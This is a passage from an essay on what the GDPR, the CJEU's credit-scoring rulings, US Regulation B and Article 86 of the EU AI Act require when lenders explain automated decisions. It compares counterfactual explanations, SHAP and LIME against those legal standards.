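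So a bank could not satisfy the GDPR by sending a refused applicant its network's weights or a transcript of the calculation behind her score. The CJEU had a practical reason for this view, but it agrees with the sceptics that a wiring diagram is not an explanation.

According to the CJEU, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and a complex calculation is no excuse for not giving one. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used the data. The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

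Of the four questions, the GDPR requires a company to answer what caused the output, and the company may be able to do this by saying what would have changed the output. The CJEU refers to the "reasons which led to" a decision, but its test does not require the company to give anyone's motives. The company also does not have to show in its explanation that its method was fair. The explanation is meant to enable the person to raise the question of fairness herself.

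The words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a post hoc method. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was consistent with a good score, but its actual assessment was bad, and the CJEU held that the company had to explain any such difference. A bank that presented LIME's linear approximation as a description of its network could have the same problem. The bank would be safer stating something narrower that it had checked by running the network, such as the income at which this applicant would have received the loan.

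The expert's list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used something like a table of points rather than a deep network. Perhaps nobody could concisely state the procedure followed by a network with thousands of inputs. Since complexity is no excuse, a lender using such a network would presumably have to switch to a simpler model or have a person make the decision.

The phone company refused the contract, and Dun & Bradstreet only produced the score. But the CJEU had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone.

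### Who gets to see the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that national law cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted CK to have.

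This gives people like CK some protection against a false explanation. A court could compare the company's account with its actual formula even if she never saw the formula herself. But if the secret is a deep network, the judge won't be able to interpret its billions of weights any more than anyone else can. An expert would have to test the network on altered applications to check the company's account.

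### What would have changed the outcome

The idea of telling people what would have changed a result owes much to Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. In 2018 they proposed that companies could explain automated decisions without opening the black box, by describing a small change to a person's data that would have led to the result she wanted. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

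λ · (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the network and d measures how different the two applicants are. The first term penalises any x′ whose score is far from the target. The program raises λ until the score is close enough.

The refused applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 2, and she needs a score just above 0. If d counts a unit of income and a unit of debt equally, the smallest change that achieves this is cutting her debt by about 1.125, to just under 0.875. If only her income changed, it would have to rise by slightly more than 1.5.

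Wachter and her colleagues suggest adjusting d for how much each input varies among the people in the data. Suppose incomes vary twice as much as debts among the bank's customers. A unit of income then counts half as much, so the rise of 1.5 counts as only 0.75, and the program's advice changes to earning more. Both answers are true, and she would also get the loan with an income of 2 and a debt just under 1.625. Like a SHAP value, the answer she receives depends on a choice somebody at the bank made.

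Counterfactual explanations have a clear advantage over LIME because the program that generates them checks its answer on the network itself. They also reveal little about the company's method. They suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next, as long as she can make the suggested change and the bank doesn't replace its network in the meantime.

Counterfactual explanations do not show whether the rule was fair. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above 2.5, whether the loan network's second input was her debt or the ethnic make-up of her street. She would learn nothing about the second input, so she would not suspect it if the bank had counted her neighbours' ethnicity against her. The CJEU's requirement that people understand which of their data a company used is therefore important. The bank would not meet that requirement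 if it named only her income.

Even a complete list of inputs and thresholds would not show whether a decision was made for good reasons. Taylor's mortgage applicant could learn exactly how many years of borrowing history she needed and still not know whether the bank had a good reason to require that many.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice may say "length of residence", for example,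 without saying that she had lived at her address too briefly.

The regulation requires the lender to give the main causes of the refusal, which it calls "reasons". The lender doesn't have to say what would have changed the outcome, what anyone's motives were, or why the factors it names should count. An applicant in Europe may therefore learn more than an American one, but the American will usually get a short answer without having to argue about what "meaningful information" means.

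Whether a post hoc method can produce these reasons depends on the model. If the model is a table of points, the lender can use a method from the commentary, which compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or for all applicants, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The loan network has no separate points for income and debt, so a lender would need something like SHAP. Depending on the comparison used, SHAP could attribute the refusal entirely to her debt or entirely to her income, and the lender could state either as the principal reason.

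In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance telling lenders that they had to give specific reasons however complicated their algorithms were. Lenders who used post hoc approximations had to be able to confirm that these were accurate. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a broad change of policy. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the 2022 guidance only interpreted, so it does not depend on how much weight the bureau now gives that guidance.

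Vredenburgh contrasts this with American discrimination law, under which employers have to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence that something is wrong. Officials look for any group hired at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hires 60 out of 100 men who apply and 40 out of 100 women, the women's rate is 67% of the men's, and the employer may have to justify how it hires. A post hoc method might help find the factor behind the gap, but the employer would still have to show that using the factor is legitimate.

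### When a person makes the final decision

The right in the CK case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. A person can use Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision.

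The first part requires a cause that lies largely outside the network. A bank would have to say whether its loan officer simply followed the score or weighed it against other information. SHAP and LIME cannot show this, because they analyse only the model. It is less clear what the "main elements of the decision" are. If the officer made up her own mind, they could well include her motivating reasons. If they include the factors behind the score, a post hoc method might help to identify those factors, provided the bank checked the results. This wording does not require the bank to show that the decision was right.

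Herbert, the personnel manager in Baum and colleagues' example, would find such a request awkward. If he rejected April because a system he didn't understand recommended it, he could honestly explain the system's role, but he could say very little about the main elements of his decision.

It isn't entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the resulting duties. Article 86 is in another chapter. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), stresses that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the postponement affects only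 particular obligations and systems.

On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect in December 2027. Until a court decides the question, a refused applicant in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if no person had a real part in the decision.
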